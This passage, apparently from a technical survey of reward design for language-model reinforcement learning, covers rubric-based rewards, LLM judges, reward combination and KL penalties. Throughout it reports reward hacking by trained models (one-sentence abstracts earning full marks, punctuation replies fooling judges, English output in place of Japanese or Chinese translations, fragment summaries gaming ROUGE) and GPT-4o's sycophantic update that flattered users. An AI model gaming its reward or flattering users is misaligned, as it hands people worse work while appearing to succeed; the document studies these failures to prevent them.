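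Rubrics improved medical answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but much of the benefit may have come from reference answers. They tested models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on the judge's overall mark, with no rubric, scored 23.9 percent. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7 percent, and using rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9 percent. Rubrics written without reference answers reached only 32.0 percent. Physicians' rubrics, at 34.8 percent, did no better than the best machine-written ones. Using one generic list for all questions did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

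GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also scored the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned to benefit from that model's mistakes. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, largely avoids this problem. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on it by up to 7 percent in relative terms, compared with training on the judge's overall score.

### Checklists compared with reward models

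In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 130,000 everyday requests. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail. These checklists led to better results than checklists based on the request alone.

The judge gave each item a score from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as the number of commas, the system averaged the program's result with the judge's score, so that each can offset errors in the other. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several scripts, while the judge gave them 95 and 0.

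The researchers used the scores to pick the better of two replies, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. They did not train on fresh rollouts. The table compares the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with versions trained using either checklists or Skywork, a leading learned reward model.

| Benchmark | Original | Skywork | Checklists |
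|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method tested that improved scores on every benchmark. But Skywork did better on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the claim in the paper's title holds mainly for requests with explicit requirements.

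In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight. The item required the reply to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context.

### Rubrics for essays and stories

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) took up the kind of task that Mu and colleagues had expected to be difficult. For each of 19,000 writing requests, a language model proposed 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have and merged them into five to eight criteria. Merging keeps the same quality from being counted twice. The model then described what a text must show to earn each range of points. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. The writing model receives the rubric along with the request.

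On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the version with 4 billion weights improved from 0.681 to 0.863. Most of this gain came before reinforcement learning, when imitating a larger model's best replies raised the score to 0.816. The same training reached only 0.766 when the rubrics were written in a single step.

Four human experts scored the anonymized texts. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the automatic evaluation, so their scores support how the judges applied the criteria but are weaker evidence of whether readers would prefer the texts as a whole.

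*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a small test of that kind. The project trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories, using each author's real continuation as a reference. With GPT-5.6 as judge, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude 5 Opus at 6.8. In a blind comparison on new stories, the project's own researchers preferred the trained model to the original 19 times out of 20. However, they found the original poor at following a story's style, so it may have been easy to beat.

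### A perfect score for one sentence

Hu, McKenna and colleagues wanted to produce artificial scientific abstracts that resemble a private collection without revealing much about any single document in it. Their paper *ACTG-ARL* (2026) describes a model that receives eight fields, such as the research area and the organism studied, and writes a matching abstract. The noise that protects privacy had reduced the share of fields the abstracts matched from 66 to 53 percent. To raise it again, the researchers used that share as a reward:

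$$r = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}\big[f_k = \hat{f}_k\big]$$

Here f_k is the requested value of field k, and f̂_k is the value that a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, finds in the generated text. Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0.

The match rate rose with PPO, but the model began to write one-sentence summaries. One of these, a complete "abstract" that scored 8 out of 8, reported an experiment on whether "larval synaptic plasticity is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation" in the fruit fly *Drosophila*.

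| Field | Requested value | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Research area | Neuroscience | "Synaptic plasticity" and "spatial memory formation" |
| Organism | *Drosophila melanogaster* | "Drosophila" |
| Approach | Laboratory experiment | "We experimentally evaluated" |
| Type of data | Physical traits or behavior | "Spatial memory formation" |
| Scale | Cellular | "Synaptic plasticity" |
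| Disease | None mentioned | No disease appears |
| Sample size | Repeated cell or animal samples | The study uses flies |
| Goal | Investigating a mechanism | "Evaluated whether" one process affects another |

The abstracts in the real collection average about 300 tokens and usually report results, but this sentence reports none. Two short phrases earn credit in several fields, the disease field gives credit when no disease is mentioned, and the sample-size field doesn't require a number.

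A better judge would not have solved the problem, because most of the eight decisions are reasonable. The fields cover only how real abstracts differ from one another, so they leave out what all of them share, such as methods and findings. A policy trained on the fields alone is not rewarded for keeping those parts. A ninth field for length would exclude this sentence, but not a 300-token text that repeats it in different words.

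Hu and colleagues detected the problem using MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones. The MAUVE score fell sharply as the reward rose. They fixed the problem by adding a text-prediction loss on the model's best-scoring samples from before reinforcement learning. This kept most of the gain in matching fields and restored the resemblance to real abstracts.

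### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Language models can look like reliable judges before training begins. In *R2-Write* (2026), three of them agreed with human assessments about 90 percent of the time on 100 writing tasks, but the texts came from a model that had not been trained on the judges' scores. Reinforcement learning makes highly scored replies more common, including those that a judge has overrated.

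Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten short replies of this kind. GPT-4o accepted a reply made only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct in up to 35 percent of cases. Specialized judges accepted such replies less often, and the paper's own models, trained to reject them, accepted almost none. A policy that found one of these replies could earn rewards without attempting the task.

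Most gaming is less obvious. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions against the same rubrics.

At regular points in training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria for which a reply had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise steadily. These figures are conservative because a criterion counted as rejected only if all three checkers rejected it.

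The training reward gave no warning. With the weak judge, it kept rising to the end, while the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- The judge accepted part of a requirement, such as one of two facts.
- It credited something that the reply had only implied.
- It accepted a related idea in place of the exact one.

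The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Using a better judge therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't use a judge. They sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap in probability should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main training runs, it closely tracked the checkers' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time real improvement stopped.

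In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study the same problem by deliberately giving a judge known biases. Since they know which replies the judge will overrate, they can tell when a policy starts to exploit those biases.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. The same models made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the rubrics, not from a difference between judges.

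On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. They were also longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The balance of criteria in the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than 9 percent to criteria that depended on its being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that replies met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The researchers note that this is a correlation. They did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, and no people compared the answers.

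Rubrics do not always make replies longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on requests with an average of seven expert-written criteria each. On the requests used to select the best version of the model, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and replies became a third shorter. The requests gave specific instructions, so extra material may be less likely to earn credit than in an answer to an open medical question.

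### Reading and repairing a rubric

The main argument for rubrics is that people can read them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance by having a language model sort 12,956 criteria by type. A learned reward model may have the same preference for long, complete answers, but it has no list of criteria to sort.

A written rule is also easier to correct than a set of human labels, because changing the rule immediately changes the score of every reply. In Mu and colleagues' project, some annotators preferred replies to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The first model trained on the human labels also refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the labels included too few examples of needless refusals. The researchers discovered this only after training, and had to repair the data and train again.

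*CARE* (2026) distinguishes a flawed criterion, which needs rewriting, from a missing one, which must be added. The bicarbonate pitfall is an example of the first, and the missing findings in the fruit-fly abstract are an example of the second. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot keep optimizing for the same list.

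Few people will read 40,000 machine-written rubrics, and even a careful reader may not notice what is missing. The judge is also a neural network, so a reader can't tell from a criterion how the judge will apply it. *PReMISE* (2026) therefore audits the rubric and the judge together. It checks whether the criteria are well constructed, whether the judge's scores are consistent and match human preferences, and whether replies written to exploit the judge can get higher scores.

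## Adding several rewards together

Most of the systems described so far use several rewards, because a policy trained on a single quality tends to sacrifice the others. Saleh and colleagues, for example, used five rewards for dialogue. The training algorithm takes one number for each text, so the designer has to choose a formula that merges the scores. The formula affects which qualities the policy can still sacrifice to raise its total reward.

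### Sums, products and vetoes

The most common formula is a weighted sum. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, used one to train a model that changes the style of a sentence, for example from "the pizza was rather bland" to "the pizza was quite delicious". Each word that the model generates earns

$$r = 2.0 \, r_{\text{style}} + 1.0 \, r_{\text{content}} + 0.5 \, r_{\text{fluency}}$$

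For words that carry the style, r_style is a classifier's probability that the sentence has the target style, minus 0.5. For all other words, r_content measures how well the word and its neighbors match the same part of the original sentence. The fluency term is the probability that a language model assigns to the word. The researchers set the weights of the three terms heuristically.

How much a term can change the total reward depends on both its weight and the range of its score. The style score runs from −0.5 to 0.5 with a weight of 2.0, and the content score runs from −1 to 1 with a weight of 1.0, so each term contributes between −1 and 1. Fluency adds at most 0.5.

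A weighted sum also fixes how much one term must rise to make up for a fall in another. In this formula, a rise of 0.25 in the style probability offsets a fall in fluency from 1 to 0. The policy can therefore increase its total reward by choosing a word that hardly fits the sentence, as long as the word sounds positive enough.

Designers can limit such trades by multiplying the scores, by adding a veto that sets the whole reward to zero if the text fails a check, or by setting a threshold so that one reward counts only if another reaches a certain level. The table compares a sum, a product and a sum with a veto for three replies, using invented scores between 0 and 1. The veto applies when coherence is below 0.3.

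| | Coherence | Positivity | Sum | Product | Sum with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced reply | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Cheerful but loosely related reply | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.38 | 1.35 |
| Cheerful but irrelevant reply | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sum ranks both lopsided replies above the balanced one, while the product ranks the irrelevant reply last. Because positivity cannot exceed 1, no reply with a coherence score below 0.36 can beat the balanced reply's product. Giving up a smaller amount of coherence for positivity can still raise the product, as the loosely related reply shows. The veto rules out the irrelevant reply but has no effect on replies that pass the check.

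Products and vetoes also have drawbacks. If every rollout scores zero on one term, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing about the other terms. The scores in a product must also be nonnegative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

### Guardrails for summaries and simpler text

Philippe Laban and colleagues at UC Berkeley added the reward terms in one system and multiplied them in the next. The earlier system, described in *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), learned to summarize news without example summaries. To measure coverage, it hid up to 15 keywords in an article and had a second network use the summary to guess them. The coverage score was how much the summary raised the share of correct guesses. The total reward was five times the coverage score plus a fluency score from a language model. Human-written summaries of the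 test articles averaged 0.39 for coverage and 0.61 for fluency, for a total of about 2.6.

The policy found several shortcuts during training, including a sentence pattern that fits almost any news story, "X talks with Y about the Z". The researchers added three checks, which they called guard rails, and subtracted 2 points from any summary that failed one:

- The summary repeats a sequence of three words.
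- It runs to the length limit without an end-of-text token, which often means that it stops in mid-sentence.
- It has a word in the same position as more than half of the last 100 summaries.

A deduction of 2 points would remove most of a human-quality summary's score, so it works almost like a veto. In the finished models, only 2 to 5 percent of summaries failed any given check.

None of the checks tested whether a summary was true. In a blind evaluation, 24 percent of the system's summaries contradicted the article, compared with 11 percent for an older system that mostly copied sentences. The next system therefore included a check for accuracy. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler language, and gave a reward of zero to any rewrite that mentioned a name not in the original. This rule also rejects some good rewrites,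 such as one that replaces La Paz with Bolivia, but the researchers found that most new names were errors. The reward was also zero if the rewrite was less than 60 percent or more than 150 percent of the original's length.

They multiplied these checks by scores for simplicity, fluency and salience, which measures how much of the original's content survives. They chose a product so that a sharp fall in any one score would lower the whole reward. To show why all three scores were needed, they trained versions that each left one out and compared their outputs on an article about a Mars rover. Without the fluency score, the model wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." Without the salience score, it left out facts, including the name of the planet. Without the simplicity score, its text was harder to read than the original, according to readability formulas.

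A product also makes the reward sensitive to a badly calibrated term. One part of the simplicity score compares how common the new words are with how common the deleted words were, on a scale from 0 to 8. If ΔZ is the difference between the two averages, the score is

$$L = \max\left(0, \; 1 - \frac{|\Delta Z - 0.4|}{0.4}\right)$$

The score is highest when the difference is 0.4, the median in simplifications by human editors, and zero when it is 0.8 or more. The paper gives "strong" (5.23) as a simpler synonym for "vigorous" (3.54). A rewrite that changed only that word would have a difference of 1.69, which would make this score, and therefore the whole reward, zero.

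In a test, people completed a comprehension task 18 percent faster on average with the finished system's texts than with the originals, and were just as accurate. The researchers did not report comparing the product of the scores with their sum, so the result is evidence for the system as a whole, but not for multiplying the scores rather than adding them.

### When one reward drowns out another

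With GRPO, the terms of a sum can have very unequal influence even if they have equal weights and the same range. GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, so each term's influence depends on how much its score varies within that group. In the next example, four rollouts have similar scores for coherence, but only two have the requested style.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
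| Coherence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Style | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.80 | 0.82 | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| **Advantage, summing first** | **1.02** | **−0.98** | **0.98** | **−1.02** |
| Coherence, normalized | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Style, normalized | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Advantage, normalizing first** | **1.00** | **0.41** | **−0.41** | **−1.00** |

Ordinary GRPO adds each rollout's scores, then normalizes the totals by the group's mean and standard deviation. The style scores then determine the advantages, with the most coherent rollout getting −0.98 and the least coherent getting 0.98. Training on this group would therefore make the policy slightly less coherent.

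The alternative is to normalize each score separately and then add the results. This gives both terms equal influence but also magnifies small differences. Rollout 2 now ranks above rollout 3, although it lacks the requested style and leads by only 0.04 on coherence. If the coherence scorer is accurate only to within a few hundredths, that ranking is mostly noise. Coherence scores of 0.8000, 0.8002, 0.7998 and 0.8000 would produce the same advantages.

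Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed separate normalization and worked out how much influence each reward has. For very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

$$\text{ordinary GRPO: } \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} \qquad\qquad \text{MO-GRPO: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward, σ_total is that of the sum, and K is the number of rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 under ordinary GRPO. Under MO-GRPO, both are 0.71.

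### Translations in the wrong language

The researchers tested the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They measured accuracy with BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference. When they trained a small Llama model with ordinary GRPO to translate English into Japanese, it learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. In one example, it produced a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability.

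The same thing happened with Chinese. The researchers then added a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese. The table shows how often the models wrote in another language and how often the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred their translations to the original model's.

| | Not in Chinese | Preferred to original | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to original, with penalty |
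|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, did no better than ordinary GRPO, because it still adds the rewards before comparing rollouts. Separate normalization prevented most of the gaming without anyone having to identify the loophole. But once the researchers knew about the loophole, ordinary GRPO with the penalty did about as well as MO-GRPO without it.

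The researchers also tried rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated in advance from other translations. This also prevented gaming and worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, so the rewards seem to need comparable scales, but not scales recalculated for each group. A fixed scale could reduce the problem of noise because it would not magnify tiny differences in a group whose scores are nearly equal. However, the researchers warn that scores vary by different amounts in different kinds of text, which can make training with a fixed scale unstable.

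Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also mean that a policy learns little. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that favors long replies with a reward for matching the length of a reference. With a Qwen model, ordinary GRPO raised the learned reward from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it had started. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter. They acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when one reward is less reliable or important than the other, and that they did not use human judges.

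### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, also normalizes each reward separately, but does so because normalizing the sum can hide how much better one reply is than another. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one rollout fails both tests. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (with the G − 1 formula) whether the other rollout passes one test or both, so passing both is reinforced no more than passing one. With separate normalization, the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the other rollout passes both.

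GDPO then normalizes the summed advantages again, this time across all the prompts in the training batch. This keeps the updates from growing as designers add more rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed.

The researchers first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent and 76.3 percent for GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format and scored 0 percent on it.

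They also trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit.

| | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
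| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more answers within the limit, but all three models were less accurate than before training. On easier tests, the two methods often scored within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent and weights each normalized reward. *APE* (2026), a system that improves prompts for image generators, switches from GRPO to GDPO when it has several rewards.

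### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Designers sometimes want one reward to have more influence than another. In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer mattered more than a short one, but brevity was much easier to learn. The models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell.

The obvious remedy is to give the length reward a lower weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-weight model and found that reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The share of overlong answers on AIME rose clearly only at 0.25. They then tried a threshold, which gives the length reward only to correct answers:

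$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the original rewards, a short wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as a long correct one. With the threshold, a wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2, so the model can no longer make up for a mistake by being brief.

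On AIME, the threshold raised the GDPO model's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the original model's 55.4 percent. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the original model's 85.6 percent. The GRPO model improved less, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of its answers were too long. With the threshold, changes to the weight also had more predictable effects. One drawback is that the policy gets no reward for brevity on problems it always gets wrong.

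### One more reward, one less loophole

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) describes a case in which each added reward removed a form of gaming that the previous ones had allowed. The aim was to reward well-constructed reasoning. A classifier labels each sentence, for example as a claim, evidence or a check on earlier work. A structure score then measures whether each step is well formed and whether the steps follow a sensible order, such as evidence followed by a claim.

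When they used this score alone, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. They added a reward for length, and the model wrote longer reasoning that was well structured but irrelevant. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both problems. The final formula was

$$R = 2.0 \, r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{structure}} + \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan(0.2 N)$$

where N is the number of sentences. The length term levels off, reaching 0.70 at 10 sentences, 0.92 at 40 and 0.97 at 100, so there is little to gain from very long reasoning.

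Although the rewards are added together, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, because accuracy is worth 2 points, while the structure score is at most 1 and the length term is always below 1. But if all the answers in a group are wrong, the advantages depend only on structure and length, so training favors the wrong answers that score best on those terms.

The trained model solved 84.7 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.9 percent for a model trained only on accuracy and length and 74.8 percent for the original model. On science questions unlike those in training, the figures were 59.9, 57.9 and 55.8 percent, respectively. These results support adding the structure score to the other rewards, but the account of the gaming comes from preliminary experiments and includes no figures.

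### A teaching chatbot and radiology summaries

Two studies that tested their rewards separately found that combining them gave a compromise. In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to teach people the contents of a passage that they had not read. The reward was a weighted average of coverage and coherence:

$$R = \beta R_{\text{coverage}} + (1 - \beta) R_{\text{coherence}}$$

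Coverage is how much the reply increases the ROUGE-1 overlap between the conversation and the passage. Coherence is a classifier's estimate that the reply belongs at this point in the conversation rather than later in the same dialogue.

The evaluators chatted with each version of the bot and then tried to fill in words missing from the passage. The table shows the results for news articles.

| Reward | Missing words recovered | Coherence, human rating (1–3) | Coherence, classifier | Overall, human rating (0–3) |
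|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 2.28 | 0.52 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 58.6% | 2.14 | 0.25 | 2.37 |
| Coherence | 40.2% | 2.40 | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Both | 52.5% | 2.57 | 0.60 | 2.53 |

The model trained on coverage copied sentences from the passage. When a user asked what the Concorde was famous for, it answered with the dates the plane had flown. The model trained on coherence tried to answer the question but garbled the facts, replying that the plane was "famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". The model trained on both rewards answered correctly that the plane could fly at over twice the speed of sound.

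The classifier gave its highest score to the model trained on coherence alone, but people found the combined model more coherent on news articles and research papers. The coverage reward seems to have limited how far the policy could exploit the classifier. But on Wikipedia passages, people rated the coherence-only model highest for coherence. The combined model had the best overall rating on all three kinds of text, though the rating scale deducted a point for each quality on which a conversation fell short, which favored balance.

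*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) combined two rewards for summaries of chest X-ray reports. The first, ROUGE-L, measured overlap with a radiologist's summary. Used alone, it can favor dangerous errors. When the radiologist's summary reported a collapsed lung, a summary that denied it scored 0.77, while a correct one in different words scored 0.44. The second reward used a program that records whether a summary mentions each of a list of conditions, such as pneumonia. This reward was the share of entries that matched those for the radiologist's summary. Training also kept the ordinary text-prediction loss.

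On reports from Stanford's hospital, the model without reinforcement learning scored 46.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and 55.9 on a measure of factual correctness. Training on overlap alone raised these scores to 49.5 and 63.2, and training on correctness alone raised them to 48.0 and 65.9. Training on both rewards gave 49.3 and 64.5, slightly below the best result on each measure. The overlap reward therefore accounted for much of the gain in correctness, even though overlap is a poor test of whether any single summary is true.

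Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports without knowing their source. They preferred the combined model in 48 percent of comparisons and the model without reinforcement learning in 28 percent. They judged the combined model more factually correct in 31 percent of comparisons and less correct in 14 percent, but more fluent in 7 percent and less fluent in 33 percent. They did not rate the models trained on a single reward, so their judgments do not show whether combining rewards was better than rewarding overlap alone.

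### How an extra reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic

An added reward can also weaken the protection an existing one provides. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

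OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with weighted reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

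In a weighted sum, the weight on one reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a rating-based reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the rating-based reward has a weight of 0.5, the frank reply scores higher, by 1.05 to 0.95. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.3. The main reward favors the frank reply by 0.3 in both cases, but the flattering reply's weighted advantage on the rating-based reward grows from 0.2 to 0.4.

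OpenAI has not published the formula or weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had some evidence that memory can make sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

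OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automatic tests looked good. A small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have done well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

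## Keeping the model close to ordinary language

A policy can raise many of these rewards by writing text that no person would write. The usual defenses are a mixed loss, which keeps text prediction in the training objective, and a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a mixed loss to train a model that summarizes articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

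$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\big(r(y) - r(\hat{y})\big) \log P(y \mid x)$$

L_ML is the text-prediction loss on the human-written summary. In the reinforcement learning loss, y is a summary sampled from the policy, and ŷ is the summary the policy writes when it always picks the most probable word. The reward r is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score of ŷ is the baseline, so training favors samples that score higher than ŷ.

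The researchers set γ to 0.9984, but this mainly makes up for the different sizes of the two losses, so text prediction has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests. Suppose a sampled summary beats the baseline by 0.05. Training raises its log-probability with a weight of 0.9984 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and that of the human summary with a weight of 0.0016, about one-thirtieth as much. But training lowers the log-probability of samples that score below the baseline, so the reward's updates partly cancel out over many articles, while the updates from human summaries all favor fluent writing.

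For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone scored highest on both ROUGE metrics and had the worst human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.0 for the mixed model's summary of the same article. Stray words such as "in" and "and" can match words in the reference, which is probably why the policy learned to add them.

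The mixed loss made the sentences readable again but did not prevent factual errors. The mixed model's summary called Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article describes only one race there, which Button missed. The mixed model also scored only about 0.3 points higher on each scale than the model trained on text prediction alone, and the paper gives no margin of error. The evidence that training on the reward alone damaged readability is much stronger.

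On a second dataset, from the New York Times, the mixed loss gave a ROUGE-1 score of 47.03, slightly below the 47.22 from the reward alone and above the 44.26 from text prediction alone. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

### The KL penalty

A mixed loss requires human-written examples of the task, and it measures how well the model predicts those examples, not how natural its own outputs are. A KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of the base model, and it applies to the text that the policy writes. It changes the reward to

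$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that programs often compute the penalty for each token, while the reward usually comes at the end of the reply. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty for using that word is 0.39 points of reward. If both models give a word the same probability, the penalty is zero.

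The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. For one prompt, the objective is

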